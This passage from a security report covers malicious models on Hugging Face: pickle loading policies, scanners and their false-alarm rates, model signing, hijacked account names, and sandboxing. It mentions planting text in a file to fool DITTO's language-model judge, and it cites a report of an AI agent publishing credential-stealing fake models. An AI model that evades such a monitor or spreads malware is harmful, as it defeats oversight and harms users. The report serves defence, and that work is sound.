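| MeloTTS (speech) | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Eleven others | 149 | 149 | 149 |

PickleBall's advantage comes entirely from four libraries. PyTorch's loader rejected all 95 of their models, while PickleBall loaded 46. Most of the remaining failures were YOLO models that refer to the same function by different names in different places. PickleBall did slightly worse than PyTorch's loader on MeloTTS, because two of the models load another pickle file when they make a prediction.

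PickleBall blocked every malicious model in the test, but those models called functions that no legitimate model would need, and nobody had designed them to defeat PickleBall. An attacker who knew the policy might combine permitted functions in a harmful way. The researchers knew of no such attack but left the question open. They also did not try to protect against harmful weights or files that only crash a program.

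Creating a policy took a median of 14 seconds per library, and enforcing it made loading about 2% slower. Preparing the libraries took more work, because the researchers had to edit the source code of 5 of the 16 by hand, changing between about 10 and 100 lines in each, before the analysis worked properly. They suggest that library maintainers could publish a policy with each release so that users don't have to do this work.

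### Why Hugging Face still accepts pickle

In its 2024 response to Wiz's tests, Hugging Face chose to keep allowing pickle, with warnings and scans by tools such as picklescan, instead of banning it or doing nothing. It called these precautions a burden on its engineering and security teams and complained that large technology companies and other open-source projects had contributed little. It did not rule out ending support later, but said it would weigh the effect on its users. Nicolas Patry, who created safetensors, urged users to replace their pickle files because the format might lose support "in the near future".

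Using data from March 2025, Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in 44.9% of 16,661 repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. About 21% of the repositories had weights only in pickle, including 29 of the 100 most downloaded. A sudden ban on pickle would have made many widely used models unavailable until someone converted them, and conversion does not always work smoothly.

Download figures are harder to interpret, although they make pickle look even more common. Monthly downloads of repositories with pickle files rose from 500 million to 2.1 billion in the two years to March 2025, according to *PickleFuzzer* (2026). About 1.7 billion of the 2.1 billion were from repositories that also offered safetensors. Since Transformers loads safetensors in preference to pickle, many people who downloaded from these repositories probably never loaded the pickle copy.

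The latest measurement, by Qin and colleagues, covered 10,023 repositories that were created between July 2025 and June 2026 and had more than 1,000 downloads a month. It found 9,544 pickle-based model files in 929 of them (9.3%). Some of the files came from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM, and the most popular had 7.2 million downloads a month.

The fall from 44.9% to 9.3% overstates how quickly pickle is disappearing, because the 2025 study included repositories of every age and the 2026 study only recent ones. Still, it suggests that most developers of popular new models now manage without pickle. Hugging Face could therefore stop accepting new pickle files, perhaps with exceptions for libraries that have no alternative yet, and cause much less disruption than a full ban would have in 2024. Older files would remain a problem as long as people kept downloading them.

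## Scanning uploads for malicious code

Hugging Face still accepts pickle files and models that come with their own code, so it uses scanners to look for dangerous ones. A scanner can miss a malicious file (a false negative) or flag a harmless one (a false positive). Judging a scanner requires both error rates, because one that flagged every file would miss nothing but be useless.

### What each scanner examines

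Hugging Face uses ClamAV to check every file in a new commit for known malware. ClamAV originally did not cover pickle attacks, according to Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning*. In 2025 Cisco, which develops ClamAV, extended it to detect malicious code in common model files, including pickle files.

Picklescan scans only pickle data. It checks the names of the functions and classes that a file would import against lists of permitted and forbidden imports. It should pass a file that imports only what PyTorch needs to rebuild tensors and flag one that imports a function for running system commands. Hugging Face maintains the lists "in a best-effort manner" and does not audit Python packages for safety.

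The name of an import does not show how a file uses it. Python's `getattr` function, for example, looks up a part of an object by name. YOLO object-detection models use it to find their own image-processing function, but an attacker could use it to find a function that runs system commands. A scanner that checks only import names has to treat the YOLO model and the attacker's file the same way.

A list of forbidden imports is also never complete, because it would have to cover virtually every Python library (Trail of Bits, *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner*, 2025). Trail of Bits' scanner, Fickling, instead uses a list of permitted imports and flags everything else. This catches unfamiliar attacks, but it also flags any legitimate model that needs an unlisted function.

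Two commercial scanners cover formats besides pickle. The security company Protect AI has supplied one of them, Guardian, since October 2024. Guardian scans the files in public repositories, including Keras models and several kinds of archive. It flags anything that can run code, whatever the code is for, because attackers can disguise harmful code as something ordinary, according to Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned*. Protect AI also pays outside researchers for reports of new attacks. It had received over 200 such reports by April 2025, and added new checks to Guardian as a result.

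The software company JFrog, whose scanner joined the Hub in March 2025, tries to work out what the code does. JFrog (2025) describes the process in four steps:

1. Find any code embedded in the model or its configuration files.
2. Extract the code and convert it back into a readable form.
3. Rewrite it in a standard notation that shows how it uses each function.
4. Dismiss the alarm if that use is harmless.

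For a YOLO model, the third step would show that `getattr` only retrieves the model's own image-processing function, so JFrog's scanner would dismiss the alarm. JFrog's method depends on judging the code's purpose correctly, a judgment that Guardian's stricter rule doesn't require.

Since October 2025 the Hub has also displayed results from VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus programs. Users can follow a link from the file's page to the full report, according to VirusTotal (2025).

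### What users see, and what they can still do

The page for a file lists each scanner's result, and the Hub combines the results into one label. Digregorio and colleagues found that this label is always the most severe one that any scanner has given, so an additional scanner can add a warning but can't remove one. If picklescan marks a file as unsafe and JFrog's scanner marks it as harmless, the file is still labeled unsafe, and only users who open the details will see the conflicting results.

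Hugging Face usually flags a suspicious model but leaves it on the site, according to *Some Models Pose Security Risk*. Anyone can still download the model, and in 2024 Wiz was able to run a flagged model on Hugging Face's own machines. *SafePickle* (2026) and Hugging Face's documentation both say that the user decides whether to use a flagged model. Hugging Face advises the owner of an unsafe file to remove it, after which the repository appears as safe again.

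The labels give users limited help with that decision. In recent, popular repositories, Qin and colleagues found 8,859 pickle-based files with a valid scan result. Hugging Face had labelled 5,840 of them "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". A user who avoided every file marked "caution" would lose about a third of these files, including one from NVIDIA with 1.5 million downloads a month. Another 685 pickle-based files had no valid result.

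### What the scanning companies report

JFrog's *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor* drew wide attention to malicious models in early 2024. JFrog's researchers had flagged about 100 models on the Hub. Around 20% of these tried to open a connection through which an attacker could control the computer that loaded them. Hugging Face had detected none of the models, but most appeared to be harmless demonstrations by researchers or curious users, according to *Hugging Face, the GitHub of AI, hosted code that backdoored user devices* (l33tdawg, 2024), a reposted Ars Technica article.

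By 1 April 2025, Protect AI's scanner, Guardian, had scanned 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories and found 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models. If each of those models has its own repository, Guardian flagged about 3.7% of repositories. Guardian flags code that could run even if it is harmless, so this figure is not an estimate of how many models are malicious.

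When JFrog's scanner launched on the Hub, the company reported that more than 96% of the models labelled "unsafe" because of pickle scanning were false positives. In a separate figure, it claimed that its own scanner eliminates 96% of the false positives from existing scanners. In its press release, JFrog (2025) said it had found 25 malicious models that no other scanner on Hugging Face had identified.

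All these figures come from companies that sell scanning products. JFrog gives examples of false alarms that others can check, but confirming the claim about its own scanner would require an independent test on files known to be safe or malicious. Its diagnosis of the existing scanners is better supported. Qin and colleagues examined all 21 "unsafe" files in their 2026 sample by hand and found them all harmless. Most were YOLO models that used `getattr` in the legitimate way JFrog had described over a year earlier.

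### Why rare attacks produce mostly false alarms

A scanner can be accurate and still raise mostly false alarms if malicious files are rare enough. Suppose a platform holds 1,000,000 files, of which 100 are malicious. Its scanner catches 95% of the malicious files and wrongly flags 1% of the others.

- It catches 95 of the 100 malicious files and misses 5.
- It wrongly flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless files, or 9,999.
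- It raises 95 + 9,999 = 10,094 alarms, of which 95 are real.

Fewer than 1 alarm in 100 is real, even though the scanner classifies about 99% of all files correctly. If *p* is the proportion of files that are malicious, *s* the proportion of those that the scanner catches, and *f* the proportion of harmless files that it flags, then the share of alarms that are real is

*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

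If the platform removes 96% of the false alarms, as JFrog claims to do, without missing any more malicious files, about 400 false alarms remain. Then 95 of about 495 alarms, or 19%, are real. This is a large improvement for reviewers, but about four out of five alarms are still false. To make half of the alarms real, the scanner would have to flag only about 1 in 10,500 harmless files.

The assumed rate of 100 malicious files per million is realistic. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* summarizes an earlier study by Zhao and colleagues that identified 91 malicious models among more than 705,000 on Hugging Face, or about 130 per million. The paper also reports its own finding of 41 among 105,000 models uploaded in spring 2026, or about 390 per million. Both studies counted models instead of individual files, and both may have missed some malicious models.

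The second of these studies also provides a direct check on the arithmetic. It ran four scanners on a subset of 10,000 models: picklescan, Fickling, ModelScan (a free scanner from Protect AI) and ModelAudit. 565 models set off at least one scanner. The researchers inspected these by hand and confirmed that 8 (1.4%) were malicious. Together, the four scanners had flagged 5.6% of the harmless models.

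### Independent tests of the scanners

Digregorio and colleagues uploaded malicious models to the Hub in 2025 to test the scanners. Picklescan and ClamAV flagged none of their new attacks. Guardian recognised some of them, in one case because Protect AI had added a rule after the researchers' discovery became public. Cisco's extension of ClamAV may have improved its results, but scanners in general are weaker against attacks that nobody has reported yet, as the Guardian case illustrates.

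Researchers have repeatedly shown that attackers can evade model scanners, so a clean result never proves that a file is safe.

The 41 malicious models from spring 2026 are a more realistic test, because people other than the researchers uploaded them. ModelScan detected 12 of the 41, picklescan 23, Fickling 33 and ModelAudit 38. The sample probably doesn't favor any one of these scanners, but it excludes any malicious model that the researchers' own detector, ModelShield, missed.

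### DITTO's analysis of context

The same function can be harmless in one file and dangerous in another. DITTO, which Qin and colleagues presented in October 2026, addresses this by examining how a file uses what it imports, as JFrog's scanner does. DITTO works in three stages.

DITTO starts loading the model with its usual library, such as PyTorch. When the library reaches the pickle instructions, DITTO takes over and simulates them. It follows routine steps exactly, but when an instruction would import something outside PyTorch's allowlist or call an untrusted function, DITTO records the action and substitutes a placeholder for the result. It also records any later use of the placeholder. This produces a history of what the file would have done, without carrying out any of the risky actions.

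Most of the steps in this history are an ordinary part of rebuilding the model. DITTO next traces back from each suspicious action through the steps that led to it and discards the rest, which reduces the average history from 2,995 steps to 404. A language model then reads the shortened history, judges whether the file is only rebuilding a model or doing something else, and writes an explanation that a person can check against the recorded steps.

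Qin and colleagues tested DITTO on 1,051 pickle-based models, 959 harmless and 92 malicious. The error rates in the table cover only the files that each scanner could process.

| Scanner | Files it could scan | Harmless models flagged | Malicious models missed | Average time per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% | 0.16 seconds |
| Picklescan | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% | 0.21 seconds |
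| Fickling | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% | 0.25 seconds |
| DITTO | 100% | 0.7% | 0% | 4.21 seconds |

Fickling's result shows that a short list of permitted imports is too restrictive, because almost every real model needs something that isn't on it. DITTO made far fewer errors than the others but was about 20 times slower, mostly because of the language model. Giving the language model the full history instead of a shortened one raised the number of false positives from 7 to 50.

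The choice of language model also affects the results. DITTO normally uses a version of DeepSeek. It missed 24 of the 92 malicious files with GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, and made no errors with a small Gemini model. The missed files were obvious demonstrations that, for example, ran a command to print a message. Whether a scanner should flag such files depends partly on the definition of "malicious", since they do no damage but show that their authors could have made them do some.

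An attacker might also put text in a file to make the language model classify the file as harmless. DITTO withstood a preliminary test of this attack, though Qin and colleagues acknowledge that a more sophisticated attempt might succeed. A platform using DITTO could reduce this risk by never letting the language model override another scanner's warning, but it would then lose much of the reduction in false positives.

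Even with DITTO's low error rate, most alarms would be false when attacks are rare. In the earlier example, flagging 0.7% of harmless files would create about 7,000 false alarms. If DITTO caught all 100 malicious files, about 1.4% of its alarms would be real. The false-alarm rate could well be lower for ordinary uploads, since the test deliberately included harmless files that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe". But the test had fewer than a thousand harmless models, which is too few to show whether it is lower.

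Small tests can also give very different results for the same scanner. *I Don't Care How You Hide It* reports that on the 336 models from the PickleBall study, most of which Qin and colleagues also used, picklescan flagged 6% of harmless models and Fickling detected 2 of 84 malicious ones. Different software versions and ways of counting files that a scanner can't process probably explain part of the gap. A platform choosing a scanner should therefore test it on a sample of its own uploads.

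### Running the model to see what it does

ModelShield loads each model in a separate process and gives it a made-up input, such as a random image. Meanwhile, it records the model's system calls, which are requests to the operating system to open a file, contact an address or start another program. It ignores calls that come from the machine-learning library and compares the rest with 195 patterns of harmful behaviour. One pattern is reading a password file and then sending a similar amount of data over the network.

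This method avoids guessing what a function is for, and ModelShield flagged none of the 252 harmless models from the PickleBall study. That result is still statistically compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 1.2%. ModelShield detected only 47 of the 84 malicious models. Of the 37 it missed, 23 ran without doing anything harmful, and most of those printed a message. Others needed software that was not installed, or were written for Windows, whereas the test ran on Linux.

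Malicious code can also wait for a particular input or date, so a model that is harmless in a test run may still harm a user. Examining the file and running it reveal different problems, and the researchers recommend doing both. In the subset of 10,000 models, ModelShield found 5 of the 8 malicious models that the other scanners had flagged.

ModelShield takes a median of 12.3 seconds per model, and one copy can process about 4,900 models a day. Hugging Face receives roughly 2,700 new public models a day, although updates to existing models would add to the load. The platform would have to run every suspicious upload on its own machines, so it would need strong isolation around the scanner.

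### Should a scanner block files or only warn about them?

One argument for blocking is that people may ignore warnings. In 2025 JFrog counted more than 28,000 models on the Hub with a "suspicious" label, including a legitimate one with 3 million downloads a month. It argued that users learn to ignore a label that appears so often. JFrog has an interest in this conclusion because it sells a product that blocks downloads, but Nguyen and colleagues also found no sign in the code they studied that developers checked flagged models before loading them. A warning on a web page is even less useful when a program downloads models automatically.

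Malicious models can attract downloads quickly. ModelShield found one within an hour of its upload, when it already had 126 downloads. Another, which gave an attacker remote control of any computer that loaded it, stayed on the Hub for three days and reached 108 downloads without a warning from any of the platform's scanners. Blocking would have helped in either case only if a scanner had flagged the model first.

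Blocking files mainly harms legitimate users. If Hugging Face had automatically blocked every "unsafe" file in the sample that Qin and colleagues examined, it would have removed 21 harmless files and no malicious ones. One of the 21 belonged to a project with 600,000 downloads a month. Blocking "caution" files too would have removed about 3,000 more. Software that depended on these files would have stopped working, and their authors would have had to convert them or appeal.

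That sample included only popular models, however, and a newly created account is a more likely source of malware. A platform could hold back a flagged upload from a new account until a person has reviewed it. A false alarm would do less harm there than with a popular model, because few people depend on a model that was just uploaded. The platform could keep the present system of warnings for established accounts, except when a previously clean model acquires code, which may mean that someone has hijacked the account.

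Such reviews look practical. If the four scanners flagged new models at the same rate as in the test of 10,000, Hugging Face would get about 150 alarms a day, of which about two would be real. Reviewing each alarm for ten minutes would take 25 hours of work a day, which a few full-time reviewers could handle. Updates and datasets would add to the work, and a better scanner such as DITTO could reduce it.

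Hugging Face already removes models once someone has confirmed that they are malicious. In November 2026 JFrog's researchers found that an AI agent was publishing fake models that steal credentials. One of these models had drawn no warning, but Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day (ThreatRoundup, *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys*, 2026). Two days later the researcher Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories for a different kind of attack and reported five malicious models in GGUF, a format for running language models on ordinary computers. The five had 2,428 downloads in total (Düzgün, *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, 2026). Hugging Face then blocked them all (Dobler, *Hugging Face sperrt fünf KI-Modelle mit versteckten Befehlen für Schadsoftware*, 2026).

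Protect AI, JFrog and Cisco sell tools that block flagged models before they reach a company's computers, so companies do not have to wait for Hugging Face to change its policy. Each organisation can choose its own threshold. A bank might accept many false alarms to avoid one infected machine, without imposing that rule on a university laboratory that tests unusual models. Individual users seldom buy such tools, which leaves them with only Hugging Face's warning.

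## Knowing who published a model

Scanners judge a file by its contents. A user can also look at its provenance, which is verifiable information about who made an artifact and whether anyone has changed it. Provenance raises three separate questions:

- Is this the file the author uploaded?
- Is the author who they appear to be?
- Is the author trustworthy?

Technical checks can help verify a file and its author's identity, but they cannot show whether the author is trustworthy. A criminal can publish an unaltered file under their own name, and a respected laboratory can publish a dangerous file by mistake.

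### Hashes, commits, badges and build systems

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a file. The widely used SHA-256 method produces 64 characters for a file of any size, and changing a single weight in a model changes the hash completely. If the researcher with the complaint-sorting model reads its hash to a colleague over the phone, the colleague can calculate the hash of the downloaded file and compare the two. A hash on the same web page as the file is much less useful, because an attacker who can replace the file can often replace the hash too. Nguyen and colleagues point out that Hugging Face's Datasets library skips the comparison by default to save time.

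Commits carry an author's name, but Git lets uploaders enter any name. Hugging Face's *Signing commits with GPG* uses Elon Musk as an example of someone a user could impersonate. To prevent this, an author can sign commits with a private key and add the matching public key to their Hugging Face account. The Hub then marks those commits "Verified". The mark connects a commit to an account, so an impostor who opens an account under a misleading name can get it too. Signatures can also be hard to check outside the website, because some users' public keys are only available within it, according to the forum thread *Location of Public GPG Keys*.

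Organisations can get a separate "Verified" badge, which means that Hugging Face has confirmed their identity, partly by checking that their members have email addresses at the organisation's domain. In the forum thread *Organization Verification*, a company's staff complained that strangers had registered its name and were using its logo. A Hugging Face employee explained that anyone may create an organisation under any unused name, and that the strangers' account had no badge. The employee suggested that the company create a new organisation, ask for a transfer or contact the legal department.

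Automated build systems can identify themselves through a trusted-publisher link, which Hugging Face announced in *Publish models from CI without HF_TOKEN* (2026). The model's owner specifies which outside code repository may publish to it, and preferably which branch and build script. When the build runs, its provider issues a signed statement describing the job. Hugging Face compares the statement with the owner's settings and returns an access token if every entry matches exactly. According to Hugging Face's *Trusted Publishers*, the token lasts an hour and works for only one repository, so a thief could do less with it than with an ordinary token.

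The link shows which build system sent an upload, but not whether an attacker had already changed the code on that system. Larson, of the Python Software Foundation, recommends combining such links with build provenance, a record of how a build system produced a file.

### How model signing works

A model signature covers all of a model's files at once and stays valid wherever someone copies them. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a format for such signatures. For the complaint-sorting model, signing and checking would work as follows:

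1. The researcher's signing program calculates a hash of every file, including the weights and the configuration.
2. It writes the file names and hashes in a list, called a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with a private key and saves the result as a separate file, leaving the model unchanged.
4. The user's program recalculates the hashes of the downloaded files and compares them with the manifest.
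5. It uses the matching public key to check the signature on the manifest.
6. It checks that the key belongs to the person or company the user expects.

The publisher lists each file's name and hash in a manifest, then signs the manifest with a private key. A changed file no longer matches its hash in the manifest, and a changed manifest no longer matches the signature. Signing the whole list also prevents an attacker from combining genuine weights with a genuine but outdated configuration file, which would be possible if each file were signed separately.

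Step 6 requires a way to connect a key to a person. A company can use its own certificates, or authors can use Sigstore, a free public service, so that they don't have to store a long-term key. The author logs in with an existing account, and Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate that ties a temporary key to that account. It also records the signature in a public log. The user's program checks both the certificate and the log entry, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) explains. A company could watch the log for signatures someone else made in its name.

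Step 6 is easy to get wrong because an impostor can also sign a model with a mathematically valid signature. The check stops impostors only if the user already knows whose signature to expect, or their software is already configured to check for it.

| Mechanism | Shows that the file is unchanged? | Shows who the author is? |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | Yes, if it comes from a reliable source | No |
| Verified commit | Yes, for that version | Only which account signed it |
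| Verified organisation | No | Yes |
| Trusted-publisher link | No | Only which build system sent it |
| Model signature | Yes, since the time of signing | Yes, if the user checks for the expected identity |

If an attacker alters a model's weights before the author signs them, the signature will cover the altered version. Google (2025) recommends signing a model during training and checking the signature at every later step, including the upload to a hub.

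### Which hubs have adopted signing

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, developed the signing tool with Google, NVIDIA, HiddenLayer and others. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* announced version 1.0, and OpenSSF made the signature format a formal specification in June 2025.

NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its NGC Catalog since March 2025, and describes itself as the first major hub to offer signatures. Signing is relatively simple for NVIDIA because it is both the author and the host, whereas Kaggle hosts models from many unrelated authors. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype in which Kaggle signs each model automatically during the upload, using the uploader's Kaggle identity, then checks the signature and displays the result. Authors don't have to learn anything new, but the signature can't be used to detect changes made between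 training and upload. OpenSSF had identified that gap when it launched the project.

On Hugging Face, authors can add signatures themselves. IBM signs all released versions of its Granite 4.0 language models. According to IBM's instructions, users have to install the signing tool and check the signature against a specific IBM email address. It is unclear whether the Hub checks any such signatures itself. If users must run the check by hand, probably only the most careful will do it. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026) lists further standardisation of signing among its future directions.

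### The fake Privacy Filter

OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text, in April 2026 (The Hacker News (2026)). OpenAI's repository was called openai/privacy-filter. The password-stealing imitation that HiddenLayer found at the top of the trending list in May was called Open-OSS/privacy-filter, and its copied description linked to OpenAI's real documentation.

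HiddenLayer also found nearly the same harmful script in six repositories under another account. The attacker had uploaded them on 24 April, almost two weeks earlier, under names based on well-known models such as DeepSeek and Qwen. Protect AI's *Unveiling AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* had already warned about fake organisations that imitate known companies on Hugging Face.

A hash would not have helped, because victims received the same file the impostor had uploaded. A verified commit would not have helped either, because the impostor could have obtained one. A missing organisation badge might have warned some visitors, but many genuine publishers have no badge. A model signature would have helped only if OpenAI had signed the original and the victim's software had required a signature from OpenAI before running anything. But the instructions were to run a script directly, which would have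 bypassed a check built into the usual loading software.

The platform was in a better position to stop this attack. It could compare new uploads with popular recent releases and hold near-copies from unrelated accounts for review. Copied descriptions are common among legitimate models too, since people often republish a model in a smaller or converted form and keep the original text. The rule would therefore cause fewer false alarms if it applied only to new accounts whose uploads include a program to run. Discounting likes from accounts with machine-generated names would have made the trending list harder to manipulate, whatever the repository contained.

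### Abandoned names that software still trusts

Software usually requests a model by author and model name, such as openai/privacy-filter. When a user or organisation deletes its Hugging Face account, the account name becomes available again. In *Model Namespace Reuse*, Saraf and Balassiano (2025) of Unit 42 showed that an attacker can register that account name, upload a harmful model under the original model's name, and wait for other people's software to request it.

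The problem has two versions. If the author deletes the account along with its models, software that depends on them stops working, so someone may notice. If the author first transfers the models to another account, Hugging Face redirects requests to the new location, so the software keeps working. Once a stranger registers the old name and recreates the model there, the redirect stops and the same request delivers the stranger's model, with no interruption for the user.

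Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two cloud services that offer models from Hugging Face, both still listed models whose authors had deleted their accounts. To test each service, Saraf and Balassiano registered one of the abandoned names and uploaded a model containing code that, once they deployed the model, gave them remote access to the environment running it. On Vertex AI, this was a container with limited access to the rest of Google's cloud. Google's green check mark beside the models meant only that they could run on the service.

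They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to reusable names, and several models with such names on Kaggle. A Kaggle user could therefore receive a hijacked model without visiting Hugging Face.

Users can protect themselves by requesting a specific commit. Git calculates a commit's identifier from its contents and history, so the attacker's new repository can't supply the requested version and the download fails. For important systems, Saraf and Balassiano recommend scanning the model and keeping a private copy. They also suggest searching a company's code, including comments and default settings, for names that have become available.

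Since the researchers reported the problem in February 2025, Google has scanned its list every day and blocked models whose author accounts no longer exist. Hugging Face could address the cause by never releasing the name of a deleted account that had published models. Some people would be unable to use a name they wanted, but that seems a minor drawback. In September 2025 Saraf and Balassiano wrote that the risk still existed.

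Signing would not automatically solve this. A check for an author's company email address would reject the stranger's model. But if a hub signs models with the uploader's account name, as in Kaggle's prototype, someone who takes over an abandoned name might pass the check. To prevent this, the hub would need to tie signatures to an account number that it never reuses.

### The conversion service

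In 2024 HiddenLayer found a way to misuse SFconvertbot, an official Hugging Face account. Hugging Face ran a web service that converted PyTorch models to safetensors. Anyone could enter the name of a public repository, even one they didn't own. The service converted the model, and SFconvertbot sent the owner a pull request, a proposed change that the owner can accept or reject.

Hugging Face's Safetensors conversion service used the script that Trail of Bits had criticised in 2023 for loading pickle files without restrictions. Hugging Face's warning appeared only to people who ran the script themselves. HiddenLayer's *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face* reports that a specially made model could run code inside the service and contact an outside server. The service's container also held the conversion bot's access token.

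An attacker with that token could have posed as the bot and sent harmful changes to any repository. HiddenLayer also tested a similar application of its own and found that changes to the running program persisted after a visitor reloaded the page. An attacker could probably have altered the conversion service in the same way and tampered with every model it converted afterwards. The researchers did not take the token, and they informed Hugging Face before publishing.

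Many owners trusted the bot. It had made 42,657 contributions, including some to Google's and Microsoft's repositories. The owners of one Google model, with 3.8 million downloads a month, had accepted the bot's pull request but rejected someone else's attempt to edit the description. HiddenLayer found no sign that anyone had tampered with that model.

Checking the sender's identity would not have exposed such an attack, because the pull requests would have come from the real bot. A safer design would load each model in a new container with no token and no internet access, then have a separate program inspect the result and send the pull request. Owners can also use a program in a sandbox to compare the original and converted files, which would reveal a substituted model because conversion should leave every weight unchanged.

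### How flagged models spread into derived ones

Developers often fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further on their own data, and publish the result as a new model. Nguyen and colleagues used the Hub's records of these relationships to check whether flagged models had spread this way. Of the 16,977 models flagged as of January 2026, 136 (0.8%) had been used as the base for at least one other model. These 136 had 419 derived models, which had been downloaded a total of 22,963 times. Scanners had flagged 43 of the derived models, or about 10%.

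That share is higher than the roughly 3.7% of repositories that Protect AI's scanner had flagged across the Hub by April 2025, but it does not prove that harmful code passed from one model to the next. Fine-tuning software normally loads the base model and writes a new file, so code hidden in the original pickle file would run on the developer's computer but usually wouldn't reach the new file. Custom Python files and Lambda layers are more likely to carry over to the new model. Developers also tend to keep the same file format, which could trigger the same warning for a harmless model.

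Inheritance from a base model also explains few of the flags. Of the 3,765 flagged models that named a base model, only 57 (1.5%) named one that was also flagged. This count should match the 43 derived models above, and it is unclear why it doesn't, but both figures are small. The real numbers may be higher because uploaders report the base model themselves and can leave it out.

The sentiment-analysis model with more than 655,000 downloads shows how a risky format can stay in use. Developers had fine-tuned it into 24 other models, and only four of these had switched to safetensors. Hugging Face's scanners had not checked most of the 24, though several had set off warnings about pickle imports. Projects that used flagged models had also published 185 software packages, mostly container images, which companies can run without knowing which models are inside.

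The researchers looked more closely at code that used 289 of the flagged models and found 533 places where a program could load a dangerous file without protection. In 272 of these, the loading function offered no safeguard. In the other 261, the developer had left out the safeguard or switched it off, though some of these may be safe with current versions of PyTorch and Transformers, which have stricter defaults. The researchers did not run the code, so they could not show that anyone had been attacked.

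Developers can get automatic warnings when a software package they use has a known flaw. Nguyen and colleagues propose machine-readable records that hubs could use to give similar warnings for models, passing them from a base model to everything derived from it. The Hub's existing records could be a starting point, but they identify the base model by name. OpenSSF is working on adding details such as training data and model version to its signatures. If model developers also signed the hash of the base model they used, a hub could trace a warning to the right derived models even after the base model's name had changed hands.

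## Isolating the workloads a platform runs

Scanning and provenance checks both miss some dangerous files, so the isolation boundary around each workload should hold even if the workload is designed to escape.

### From process limits to dedicated machines

Programs reach the kernel through system calls, and a bug in how the kernel handles one can give a program control of the whole machine. Isolation boundaries differ mainly in how much of the kernel a hostile program can reach.

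Process limits are the weakest boundary. On Linux, seccomp blocks system calls that a program should not need, and Landlock restricts the files it can open. For example, Landlock can stop a worker that converts tables from reading a password file. The program still shares the kernel with everything else on the machine, so a bug in any permitted call can defeat the limits. The limits also cover only the programs that a developer applies them to. As of May 2026, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code restricted the shell commands it ran but not its file tools, according to Digital Applied (2026). Process limits work well as a second layer because they stay active when a program tries to leave its container, according to NVIDIA's *Which agent sandbox is designed for running untrusted AI-generated code safely*.

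A container gives a program its own view of the machine's files, processes and network connections, and caps its memory and processor time, but it still shares the host machine's kernel. According to the documentation of gVisor, a stronger alternative, in a standard container "the workload is only one system call away from host compromise", as quoted by Augment Code. gVisor's developers have an interest in that comparison, but iximiuz Labs also advised against running untrusted workloads on a shared kernel after the July 2026 intrusion. Containers can also fail without a kernel bug, for instance if an operator gives a container administrator rights or access to the host's disk.

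gVisor, which Google built, puts a second kernel between the program and the real one. This user-space kernel runs as an ordinary program, handles most system calls itself and makes only a limited set of calls to the machine's own kernel. An attacker usually has to find a bug in gVisor and then another way through the layer below. The extra step slows down programs that make many system calls, such as those that open thousands of small files, but has little effect on long calculations. Some programs fail because gVisor lacks a function they need.

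A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own kernel and very few virtual devices. The best-known software for running microVMs is Firecracker, which Amazon built for Lambda, its service for running customers' short programs, according to manveerc's *AI agent sandboxing in 2026*. A hostile program that takes over the kernel inside its microVM still has to get through the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines on a physical one. Tenants share the hypervisor and the processor, so hypervisor bugs can break this boundary, as can processor flaws that let one program infer another's data from small differences in timing.

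The strongest option is to give each tenant a dedicated physical machine. Tenants then share only the network, the storage systems and the software that manages the machines. An attacker can still reach other tenants by stealing a management credential or finding an internal service that accepts requests from any caller. The platform also has to erase each machine thoroughly before the next tenant gets it.

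The costs depend on the workload, and access to graphics processors (GPUs) often matters most on a model-hosting platform.

| Boundary | Effect on speed | Start-up | GPU access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process limits | Very small | Almost immediate | Direct |
| Container | Very small | Often under a second once the image is on the machine | Direct, with help from privileged software on the host |
| User-space kernel | Small for calculations, larger for many system calls | Similar to a container | Through the host's GPU driver, for supported functions |
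| MicroVM | Small, but each one needs memory for its own kernel | Up to about a second | Difficult with Firecracker; some other virtual machines can take over a whole GPU |
| Dedicated machine | None | Minutes | Full |

Deno, which runs web applications for developers, reports that its microVMs start in under a second. A delay of that size matters more for short jobs than for long ones. If a new microVM takes 1 second to start, a dataset conversion that used to take 20 seconds would take 21, or 5% longer. A prediction that used to take 0.1 seconds would take 1.1, or 11 times as long. A platform can therefore start a new microVM for every conversion, but for predictions it would do better to keep one running for each customer.

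Some rankings, including manveerc's, also list confidential computing, which encrypts a workload's memory so that even the machine's operator cannot read it. This protects a customer's data from the platform, or from an attacker who has taken over the host. It does not restrict what a hostile workload can do, so a platform would still need another boundary.

### Egress and admission control

A platform also needs egress control, which limits the addresses a workload can contact, because a separate kernel does not stop a program from using the network. If a microVM can reach an internal database that requires no password, an attacker inside the microVM can get into the database without breaking out.

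The safest rule is to block every address except the few that the workload needs. The University of Cambridge recommends something close to this for AI coding agents. Its sandboxes can at first reach only common development services, and each project lists any other sites it needs in a file stored with the code. Hugging Face can't easily do this for Spaces, because users build them to call many different outside services. It can be much stricter about internal addresses, such as the metadata service, because no customer's application needs them.

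A program restricted to a short list of permitted addresses can still reach other sites indirectly if one of those addresses belongs to a server that fetches web pages or software packages on request. The platform should therefore check what each permitted service can do for its callers, as well as who may call it.

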